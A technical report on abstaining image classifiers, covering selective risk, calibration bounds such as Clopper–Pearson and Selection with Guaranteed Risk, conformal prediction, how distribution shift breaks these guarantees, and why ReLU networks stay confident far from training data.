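# Why abstention guarantees fail under distribution shift and adversarial inputs

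## What an abstaining image classifier does and promises

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An ordinary classifier labels every image, even one that is blurred or shows nothing on the list. An abstaining classifier can also return no label, which is useful wherever a wrong label does more harm than a delay. Statisticians have developed methods that guarantee, with a stated probability, that the error rate among the returned labels stays below a set limit. This guarantee depends on future images resembling the ones engineers used to set it up, which they often don't in practice.

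*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) groups abstention with electrical fuses and boiler valves as ways for a system to stay safe when it cannot do its job. When a classifier abstains, a human operator typically examines the case and supplies the answer, so the comparison holds only if someone is free to do so.

In *Tailored for Real-World*, Ianni, Soans and colleagues (2020) described a system that sorts digitised microscope slides of skin biopsies into four broad classes. They developed it on 5,070 slides from one laboratory and tested it on 13,537 slides from three others. When it labelled everything it could, it got 78% of specimens right, well short of what a laboratory would want. But the system also gives each result a confidence score, which a laboratory can use to decide which specimens the software labels and which go to a pathologist.

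### The threshold and what it trades

An abstaining image classifier has a classifier f, which proposes a label, and a confidence score κ, which should be higher when the label is more likely to be right. The score need not be a probability, but it has to rank the images sensibly. Someone chooses a threshold θ, and the system answers if κ ≥ θ and abstains otherwise. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls this combination a selective classifier.

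For a random image X with true label Y, two quantities describe the result:

- acceptance rate = P(κ(X) ≥ θ), the fraction of images that the system answers
- selective risk = P(f(X) ≠ Y | κ(X) ≥ θ), the error rate among the images that it answers

Suppose a slide classifier mislabels 100 slides in every 1,000 when it answers them all. With invented but plausible numbers, raising the threshold might do this:

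| Threshold | Slides answered | Wrong answers | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Slides referred | Right labels among those referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% | 200 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% | 500 | 405 |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom row removes 35 more errors but sends the pathologist 300 more slides, 265 of which the software had classified correctly. The risk–acceptance curve plots selective risk against acceptance rate for every possible threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve.

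*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the curves of real systems with the curve from a perfect ordering, in which every right prediction scores above every wrong one. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, a perfect ordering gives zero selective risk at any acceptance rate up to 90%, and a risk of 1 − 0.9/c at a higher rate c. The 5% risk in the middle row is therefore entirely a gap between the real ordering and a perfect one. Some of that gap comes from images that nobody could label with certainty, and some from a score that ranks badly. Rescaling the scores to better match the probability that a prediction is right helps little, because it leaves the order of the images almost unchanged.

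Real curves vary widely from task to task. Ianni and colleagues fixed three thresholds. The loosest answered 81% of specimens with 83% accuracy, the middle one answered 46% with 94% accuracy, and the strictest answered only 20% with 98% accuracy, leaving a pathologist to read the other four in five. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network with about 93.5% accuracy and got selective risk below 1% while answering 79% of the test images.

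In selective classification, "coverage" means the share of inputs the classifier accepts. In conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate labels instead of a single label, it means the probability that the set contains the true label. For a classifier of pathology slides, 90% coverage in the first sense means that it abstains on a tenth of the slides and leaves them to a pathologist, while in the second sense it means that a tenth of the label sets omit the right diagnosis. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines abstention with prediction sets and uses "coverage" in the first sense. This report uses "acceptance rate" for the share of inputs accepted and "set coverage" for the probability that a set contains the true label.

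### Chow's rule and the usual scores

The reject option predates deep learning by half a century. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, where worn type and electrical noise corrupt the input. He treated recognition as a statistical decision problem, and one of his criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rejection rule and derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

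Let p be the probability of the most likely class given the image. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of d, answering has the lower expected loss exactly when 1 − p < d. So the system should abstain when p falls below 1 − d. If a misdiagnosis is ten times as bad as a referral, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability, but a trained network supplies only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy. Much of the later work on abstention is a search for a better number to use in place of p.

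The most common score is softmax confidence. The last layer of a classifying network usually converts its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of these is the score, so it requires no extra computation. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a random selection of internal units each time, and treats variation in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. The skin-slide system similarly makes 30 predictions per slide, averages them for each class and uses the largest average. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with different random starting points, and the score is their average confidence or some measure of their disagreement. Training them all takes more computation than training one network.

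A trained rejection head lets the network decide whether to abstain. SelectiveNet, the main example, adds a second output and trains it jointly with the classifier, so that the network learns which images to classify at a chosen acceptance rate.

None of these is best in every case. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, ran 18 methods on 44 datasets and found that the best choice depended on what the user cared about. The plain softmax score has done surprisingly well. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that at a 60% acceptance rate the error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested whether it helps to add a measure of how far an image lies from typical members of its predicted class. Adding it made the ranking worse.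 A random wrong prediction was rated more doubtful than a random right one 92% of the time without the distance measure and 88% of the time with it. The test used one network and one dataset, so it is weak evidence against distance measures in general.

Evidence that uncertainty scores identify unreliable predictions is mixed for tissue images. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, two pathologists examined a lung slide and found that nearly all the high-confidence regions showed unambiguous cancer, while the low-confidence regions lacked clear glandular structure. But for the lung-tissue classifier in *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, Monte Carlo dropout gave almost the same spread of uncertainty for right and wrong predictions. Referring the most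 uncertain cases would not have caught a disproportionate share of the errors at any threshold.

### Abstention as a third outcome

A safety specification defines what a system must or must never do. For example, the slide classifier might be required never to label a malignant specimen "benign". A wrong "benign" breaks this rule but an abstention does not, so the specification has to allow for "no answer" as well as "yes" and "no".

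Kleene's three-valued logic can represent an abstention by adding the value "unknown" to true and false. For example, the statement that both slides from a patient are benign is false if one slide is malignant, whatever the other shows. If one is benign and the system abstains on the other, the statement is unknown, and the patient's report has to wait. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) applies this logic to safety monitoring. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) similarly define software monitors with the verdicts true, false and "?".

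A monitor of that sort returns "true" only when its observations and a model of the system together establish that answer. A selective classifier, however, returns "benign" when a score exceeds a threshold, and some of its answers will be wrong even though it can abstain.

The system can therefore fail by answering when it should have abstained or by abstaining when its answer would have been right. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports both kinds of failure. The classifier got 34 of 1,000 test scans wrong. Its abstention rule withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong and 6 were correct. Selective risk fell from 3.40% to 2.24%, a real improvement for so few referrals, but the system still gave 22 wrong answers.

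A specification that mentions only the first failure is easy to satisfy, since a classifier that refers every slide never mislabels one. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) consider it inadequate for practical use either to answer nearly everything badly or to answer very little well. Designers therefore either cap the selective risk and maximize the acceptance rate, or fix the acceptance rate and minimize the risk. Most of the guarantees in this report take the first form.

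### What the guarantee covers

To get a guarantee, engineers set aside a calibration set of labelled images not used in training, and an algorithm uses it to choose the threshold. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's version, the user sets a target risk r* and a small failure probability δ. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk is no higher than r*. The δ allows for the chance that the calibration set contains too many easy images. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used δ = 0.001.

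The selective risk in that promise is an average over the population of images that the system will answer. If a laboratory has a guaranteed ceiling of 2% and the software labels 500 slides a week, ten wrong labels a week are consistent with the guarantee. The guarantee does not mean that the slide now on the screen has at most a 2% chance of being mislabeled, because that slide may be one of the hard ones.

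Gogulapati makes the same point about individual images and distinguishes the target error rate, the upper bound computed from the calibration set, and the error rate measured on test images. With a 5% target and 1,000 calibration images, a classifier using a softmax-based score answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. Most of the gap between 2.05% and 5% exists because the bound has to allow for chance in a modest sample and for the many candidate rules being tested. With 250 calibration images, the distance score could not certify the 5% target at any threshold.

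An average can also hide the errors that matter most. In one experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, answering only the most confident quarter of gastrointestinal images raised accuracy from 68% to 85%, but the classifier detected only 61% of the abnormal cases it answered. Most of the gain came from recognising normal tissue. A clinic that looked only at the selective risk would miss this, and a ceiling on overall error would not prevent it.

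### When the images change

These guarantees assume that the calibration images and later images come from the same distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the two sets, and it has three main kinds.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a laboratory's new scanner might produce pinker slides without changing the correct diagnoses. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) also classes changes in patient demographics as covariate shift.

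Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, as when a laboratory starts to receive slides from a melanoma clinic and the share of melanomas triples. The standard definition assumes that the images within each class look the same as before. Roschewitz and colleagues instead hold fixed the probability of each label given the image, but by Bayes' rule that probability generally changes when the class frequencies do. They also warn that a correction designed for label shift can badly degrade a model's calibration if the shift is actually covariate shift.

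Conditional shift is a change in the correct label for a given input. If pathologists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, a slide that was correctly labeled "benign" last year may now be correctly labeled "malignant", even though the image is identical. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) call this "concept shift" in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*.

Real deployments tend to mix them. Ianni and colleagues set their three thresholds to give 90%, 95% and 98% accuracy on slides from the laboratory where they developed the system. At three other laboratories, which used different scanners and staining, the same thresholds gave 83%, 94% and 98%, even after the classifier was fine-tuned on about 520 slides from each. The thresholds had no formal guarantee, but one computed on the first laboratory's slides would have covered only that laboratory.

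An out-of-distribution image is of a kind absent from the training data, and often none of the classifier's labels fits it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a driving system whose classes do not include dogs. It adds that such an image may be harmless and that a familiar one may still be dangerous. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish abstaining because an input is ambiguous from abstaining because it is novel. An ordinary classifier is much better suited to detecting ambiguity, because it learns how labels depend on images but not which images are common.

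An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the system fail, such as altering the pixels of a melanoma slide too slightly for a pathologist to notice. An attacker can target a selective classifier in two ways. The first is to make it give a slide the wrong label with a score above the threshold, so that the slide never reaches a pathologist. The second is to push the scores of correctly labelled slides below the threshold, which produces no wrong labels but overloads the pathologist with referrals.

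## How calibration produces a guarantee, and what is lost when deployment data differ

To guarantee a limit on selective risk, an engineer runs the trained classifier on the calibration set, keeps the images whose scores reach some threshold, and counts the wrong labels among them. If the classifier accepts 1,000 images and gets every one right, its true error rate on accepted images is probably low, but it may not be zero. The engineer has to calculate how high the rate could still be, and account for having tried several thresholds before choosing one.

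### From a count of errors to a bound

If the true error rate among accepted images is b, each accepted calibration image is wrong with probability b, independently of the others, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 images is (1 − b)^1000, which is about 1 in 23,000 if b is 1% and 37% if b is 0.1%. Seeing no errors therefore nearly rules out an error rate of 1%, but is only weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

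To get a bound, the engineer picks a failure probability δ and finds the error rate at which a count this low would have probability exactly δ. With δ = 0.001 and no errors in 1,000 images:

(1 − b)^1000 = 0.001, so b = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.69%

With x errors among n accepted images, b solves the general version of the same equation:

Σ (j = 0 to x) C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

Statisticians call this inverting the binomial, and the result is the Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound is too low only if the calibration set contains unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ. The calculation uses only the two counts and no other information about the network or the images.

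Cruder formulas give much looser bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard textbook bound, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, which gives 5.9% for the same thousand error-free examples. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) calculates the effect on small calibration sets. With 200 calibration examples, δ = 0.1 and a correction for testing 200 candidate thresholds, certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires 73 accepted examples with no errors if the engineer inverts the binomial. Hoeffding's inequality requires 380, so 200 examples could not certify even a perfect detector.

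### Searching for the threshold

The bound above holds for one threshold chosen in advance. In practice nobody knows in advance which threshold will meet the target risk r* while accepting as many images as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for it with an algorithm they call Selection with Guaranteed Risk:

1. Sort the m calibration images by confidence score.
2. Use the score of the middle image as a trial threshold, and count the accepted images and the errors among them.
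3. Invert the binomial at failure probability δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. Call the result b*.
4. If b* is below r*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise try a higher one. Each step halves the range that remains.
5. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound b*.

Dividing δ by k accounts for the k bounds computed during the search. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, so the probability that any fails is at most δ. With 5,000 calibration images, k is 13, and the bound for 1,000 images with no errors rises from 0.69% to 0.94%. The guarantee applies to the returned b*, which can be far from r* if the scores rank the images poorly, so a user should check b*.

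This argument has a gap. The binomial bound requires a threshold that does not depend on the calibration labels, but the search picks later thresholds using the error counts from earlier ones. The proof sketch in the 2017 paper treats each threshold as fixed. Zhou and Wang's rule avoids this problem by dividing δ by the number of calibration examples, which covers every threshold the search could have reached. For the error-free thousand among 5,000 images, that raises the bound to 1.5%. The 2017 paper's smaller divisor remains in use, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

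Many practitioners skip the bound and choose the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is within the target. This tends to select a threshold whose calibration error is low by chance. In simulations with 200 calibration examples, Zhou and Wang found that the error rate under this shortcut exceeded a 5% target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Under binomial inversion, the error rate never exceeded the target, but the method accepted fewer than 1% of inputs because 200 examples are too few to certify a 5% error rate with an imperfect score.

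Geifman and El-Yaniv's results are now mainly of historical interest. For CIFAR-10, they calibrated on about 5,000 images and tested on another 5,000. With a target error rate of 5%, the classifier answered 96% of the test images and got 4.9% of those wrong. For ImageNet, they calibrated on about 25,000 images. A ResNet-50, a common network at the time, answered 49% of the test images at a 5% target, with 4.7% of those answers wrong. When an answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses, it answered 59% at a 2% target, with 1.9% wrong. None of the measured error rates exceeded its published bound.

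The published bounds look too tight, though. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a bound of 0.99%, and its figures imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. Inverting the binomial for those counts at δ = 0.001 gives a bound of about 1.3% for a single fixed threshold, and 1.5% after dividing δ by 13. The same calculation gives about 2.3% for the 2% result on ImageNet. The measured error rates are unaffected, but the counts do not support a 99.9% guarantee at the stated targets.

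### Where the proof needs the same images

Write P for the distribution of the calibration images with their labels, and Q for the distribution in deployment. The proof for a fixed threshold then has three lines:

1. The accepted calibration images are independent draws from the accepted part of P.
2. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the accepted part of P is at most b*.
3. That error rate is the selective risk in deployment.

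Line 3 fails under distribution shift. Lines 1 and 2 remain true, so the certificate is still correct about the calibration population, but it no longer describes the images the system is answering. A tighter bound or a smaller δ would not help, because both improve only line 2.

Zhou and Wang separated the two kinds of failure in an experiment. They simulated six groups of data that differed in how often errors occurred and in how well the score identified them. In one version, they mixed all six groups into both the calibration and test data. In the other, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the remaining three. With a 10% target and δ = 0.1, the selective risk exceeded the target in none of 100 trials with mixed groups and in 27 of 100 with unseen groups. Both versions used the same bound, so the change of groups caused the failures.

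They repeated the test with a detector that distinguishes real photographs from AI-generated ones, holding out three of seven image generators from calibration. At a 20% target, the overall failure rate was only 6%, within the 10% that δ allows. But the failures depended almost entirely on which generators were held out. Over 100 repetitions, the target was never exceeded when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, and it was exceeded every time when the test set included all three. A laboratory deploys its system in one place, with one particular mixture of inputs, so a low average failure rate across possible mixtures provides limited assurance.

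One precaution is to compute a separate threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In the simulation, this cut failures from 27 in 100 to 1 in 100, but the acceptance rate fell from 62% to 2%. It also gives no guarantee for a new group that is harder than every calibration group.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a calibration set to make a different promise, that a set of labels will contain the true one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give both the method and its proof. It needs a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits image x badly. A common choice is one minus the softmax probability of y. For a target set coverage of 1 − α:

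1. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration images.
2. Sort these scores, and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 999 calibration images and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with a softmax probability of at least 0.15.

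The proof ranks the unknown score S of a new image's true label among the 999 calibration scores. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S is among the 900 smallest of the resulting 1,000 scores. If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, and the engineer fixed the score function beforehand, then the 1,000 scores are exchangeable too. S is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it is among the 900 smallest is 90%, and ties can only raise that chance.

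The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier achieves the same set coverage by returning larger sets. With fewer than nine calibration images, the method has to return every label to guarantee 90%. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. With 999 calibration images, a particular laboratory's set coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. Selection with Guaranteed Risk separately controls the chance of an unlucky calibration set, through δ.

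Under distribution shift, the proof fails at the line "S is equally likely to have any rank". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the calibration slides are easy and 10% are hard. The prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of easy slides and 45% of hard ones, so overall set coverage is the guaranteed 90%. If the laboratory then takes on a specialist clinic and half of the slides it receives are hard, set coverage falls to 70%. Under this covariate shift, the scores of new slides tend to rank near the top, and a value of q chosen on mostly easy slides is too low for them.

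### Answering only when the set has one label

Conformal prediction can return a set of several labels, such as three diagnoses, rather than a single answer. One way to turn it into an abstaining classifier is to answer when the set has exactly one label and abstain otherwise. A set coverage of 95% does not mean that 95% of these answers are right.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derived the error rate for two classes. An empty set always misses the true label, and a set with both labels never does. When the overall miss rate is exactly α, it follows that

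α = P(empty set) + P(one label) × (error rate of the one-label answers)

and therefore

error rate of the one-label answers = (α − P(empty set)) / P(one label)

On 1,000 slides that are each either benign or malignant, prediction sets with 95% coverage miss the right diagnosis 50 times. If no set is empty and 600 slides get both labels, those 600 sets all contain the right diagnosis, so all 50 misses are among the 400 slides that the system answers. Its selective risk is therefore 12.5%, compared with a 5% miss rate across all slides. With more than two classes, a set of several labels can also miss, so the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate instead of its exact value.

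Such a rule may also abstain often. On a dataset of chemicals classified by whether they biodegrade, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour method gave one-label sets for at most about 40% of cases, whatever α they chose, so it had to abstain on about 60% or more.

A laboratory can use the formula to estimate the error rate of its answers from an ordinary batch of slides, because it can count empty and one-label sets without knowing any true labels. The estimate is noisy when few sets have one label. It also assumes that the miss rate is still α, so it cannot be used to detect a shift. If a new scanner makes the classifier overconfident, some two-label sets become one-label sets, P(one label) rises, and the estimated error rate goes down even as the real one goes up.

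A guarantee that holds on average over all images may not hold for the images that a rule selects. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines a stronger property, set coverage conditional on selection. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to achieve a version of it by applying the selection rule to the calibration images as well and computing q only from those it selects. This works if the data are exchangeable and the rule does not depend on their order. The method leaves fewer images for calibration and may produce larger sets, so an image that the rule selected for an answer can end up with two labels. A bound on selective risk avoids the original problem because selective risk is the error rate among accepted images.

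### How much a shift can cost

Total variation distance is a natural way to measure the size of a shift when working out how much set coverage a small shift can remove. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Fix a calibration set, and with it the value of q. For a new image X with true label Y, the prediction set contains the true label when s(X, Y) ≤ q. This event has one probability under P and another under Q, and by definition the two differ by at most the total variation distance d(P, Q). Averaging over possible calibration sets gives

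set coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

A 90% guarantee therefore drops to 85% if the distance is 0.05. More generally, if a quantity always lies between A and B, its averages under P and Q differ by at most (B − A) · d(P, Q). *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to bound other losses, such as the fraction of an image's correct labels that a prediction set leaves out.

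Their inequality also gives a bound on selective risk. Suppose that the selective risk is r and the acceptance rate is a on the calibration distribution, and let c = r + d/a, where d is the distance. Assign each image the value 1 − c if the system answers it wrongly, −c if it answers correctly, and 0 if it abstains. The average of this quantity under P is −d. Its values span a range of 1, so its average under Q is at most 0, which rearranges to

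selective risk in deployment ≤ r + d/a

Because the distance is divided by the acceptance rate a, selective risk can rise more for systems that accept fewer images. At a distance of 0.05, it could rise by about 6 percentage points for a system that accepts 80% of images and by 25 for one that accepts 20%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound on set coverage that does not require a single calibration distribution or independent images. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new one. Let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new example and the i-th calibration example swapped, and let R(Z) be the list of scores for the examples in Z. The engineer gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and uses a weighted version of the quantile q. Then

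set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, so every distance is 0 and the usual guarantee holds. Otherwise, each swap can weaken the guarantee, and the sum adds up these losses. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the bound for ordinary conformal prediction. For independent examples, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. With one calibration distribution P and one deployment distribution Q, this allows a loss of nearly 2d, so the direct argument above is better by a factor of two. The general bound is useful when the calibration images come from several sources or from different times. An engineer who expects gradual drift can give old images less weight, but this reduces the effective sample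 size.

The distances in this bound are between scores, not images. A scanner that tints every slide pink makes the new images very easy to tell from the old ones, so the distance between the two image distributions is close to 1. But if the tint hardly changes the classifier's scores, little set coverage is lost.

Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on Australian electricity data, with a target of 90% set coverage. The ordinary method achieved 85.2% when the data arrived in their real order and 89.9% after random shuffling, which makes the data exchangeable. Giving more weight to recent observations raised coverage in the real order to 89.0%.

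### Why calibration data cannot reveal the distance

These bounds would be far more useful if an engineer could calculate d(P, Q) before deployment, but the calibration set is a sample from P alone. The distance could be 0, if Q equals P, or nearly 1, if the two barely overlap, and anything the engineer computes from the 5,000 calibration images would be the same in both cases.

Unlabelled images from deployment help somewhat. If a test flags 70% of them and only 10% of the calibration images, the distance is at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. But this is only a lower bound, and a guarantee requires an upper bound. Unlabelled images also cannot reveal conditional shift, because only new labels would show that some of the old answers are now wrong.

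Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is typically unknown, although an assumption such as slow drift can limit it. Barber and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee set coverage on a wholly new distribution without further assumptions. They leave open whether one could detect from the data that the loss of coverage is likely to be large. Methods that reweight the calibration images or adjust the threshold as labels arrive therefore need extra information.

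### When a tenth of the images are unfamiliar

A small amount of unfamiliar data can do a lot of damage. Suppose that a system accepts 80% of familiar images and gets 1% of those wrong, comfortably within a 2% guarantee. In deployment, 10% of the images are of a kind that none of its labels fits. It accepts 40% of these, and all of those answers are wrong. For 1,000 images:

| | Images | Accepted | Wrong answers |
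|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 720 | 7.2 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 47.2 |

Selective risk is 47.2/760, or about 6.2%, more than three times the guaranteed limit. The system rejects 60% of the unfamiliar images and only 20% of the familiar ones, but the unfamiliar images it accepts still account for 5% of the answers and 85% of the errors. The overall acceptance rate falls only from 80% to 76%, which a laboratory could easily mistake for normal weekly variation.

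The total variation distance here is at most 0.1 because nine-tenths of the deployment data come from the old distribution, so the bound r + d/a allows a selective risk of up to 13.5%. The actual risk is lower because the system rejects most of the unfamiliar images. Prediction sets come closer to their worst case. They always miss on unfamiliar images, which have no correct label to include. If set coverage is 90% on familiar images, overall set coverage is 81%, just above the lower bound of 80%.

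This system would have to reject about 93% of unfamiliar images to keep its selective risk below 2% without changing how it treats familiar ones. Raising the threshold can increase that risk. Suppose a stricter threshold accepts 40% of familiar images, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The system then gives 390 answers, about 30 of them wrong, and its selective risk rises to 7.8%. A higher threshold helps only if it removes a larger share of the accepted unfamiliar images than of the accepted familiar ones, which depends on the scores the network gives to unfamiliar images.

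## Why classifier confidence stays high far from the training images

A classifier's raw outputs, one for each class, are its logits. Softmax converts logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, the larger probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 3 gives about 95% whether the logits are 4 and 1 or −20 and −23. The formula does not account for whether the image resembles the training data.

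Ordinary training doesn't make up for this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It needs features that separate the two animals, and an aeroplane may have some of them. If pointed shapes count towards "cat", an aeroplane's wings and tail could lead it to predict "cat" with high confidence.

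### Confidence along a ray

For a large family of networks, confidence almost always approaches 100% as an input moves far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks. A hidden unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The theorem also covers convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. The proof has three steps:

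1. Each hidden unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is affine, which means that its logits are Vx + a for a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. The inputs that share a pattern form a flat-sided region, and there are finitely many regions.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them for good.
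3. In that final region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l), where v_k is row k of V. If v_k·x is larger than the same product for every other class, each gap grows in proportion to α, and the probability of class k tends to 1.

The condition on the weights is that no two rows of V are identical in any region, because identical rows would keep the gap between two classes constant. Classes with different rows can still tie for the largest product, but only for a negligible set of inputs, so the theorem holds for almost every x. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking the condition unless its output was constant.

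A small example has a single input number x and two classes with logits 2x and −x. For positive x the gap is 3x:

| x | Gap | Confidence | Confidence with all logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.711 |
| 10 | 30 | above 0.9999 | 0.953 |
| 30 | 90 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

If all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the classifier is more confident at x = 3 than at any of them.

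The last column shows temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides every logit by a constant T. With T = 10, the confidence at x = 10 equals the unscaled confidence at x = 1. A larger T means that x must be larger before the confidence becomes high, but for any fixed T the confidence still tends to 1 as x grows.

A threshold on the confidence also fails, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. In the example, a threshold of 0.999 rejects every training input and accepts only inputs above 2.3 or below −2.3, which are more than twice as far from zero as any training input. A second rule that rejects unusually large gaps would catch these inputs.

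### A network whose confidence fades with distance

Radial basis function networks have the opposite property. Such a network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the N training points:

f_k(x) = Σ (l = 1 to N) w_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

In a radial basis function network, all the basis functions are close to zero far from every training point. The logits are then nearly equal, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

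Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability is between 9% and 11% once the distance r reaches about 2.6. Making A a hundred times larger raises that distance only to 3.4.

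An abstaining classifier of this kind would reject anything far from its training data. But r measures distance between raw inputs, and two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixel values. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of proving a similar result for some class of neural networks.

### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for images

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying an image by 8 usually makes it invalid. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that software can easily detect such images.

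Hein and colleagues tested how much the theorem matters in practice. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, this leaves about 88% of the values at the maximum, so the image is mostly white. On each of four datasets, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. Networks can therefore be highly confident about meaningless images within the valid range, although the theorem doesn't prove that such images must exist there.

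Layer normalisation also puts many current networks outside the theorem, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. The operation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so making the activations larger has no lasting effect. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits then stay bounded and confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, does not keep the logits bounded, because after training it divides by fixed numbers calculated from the training data.

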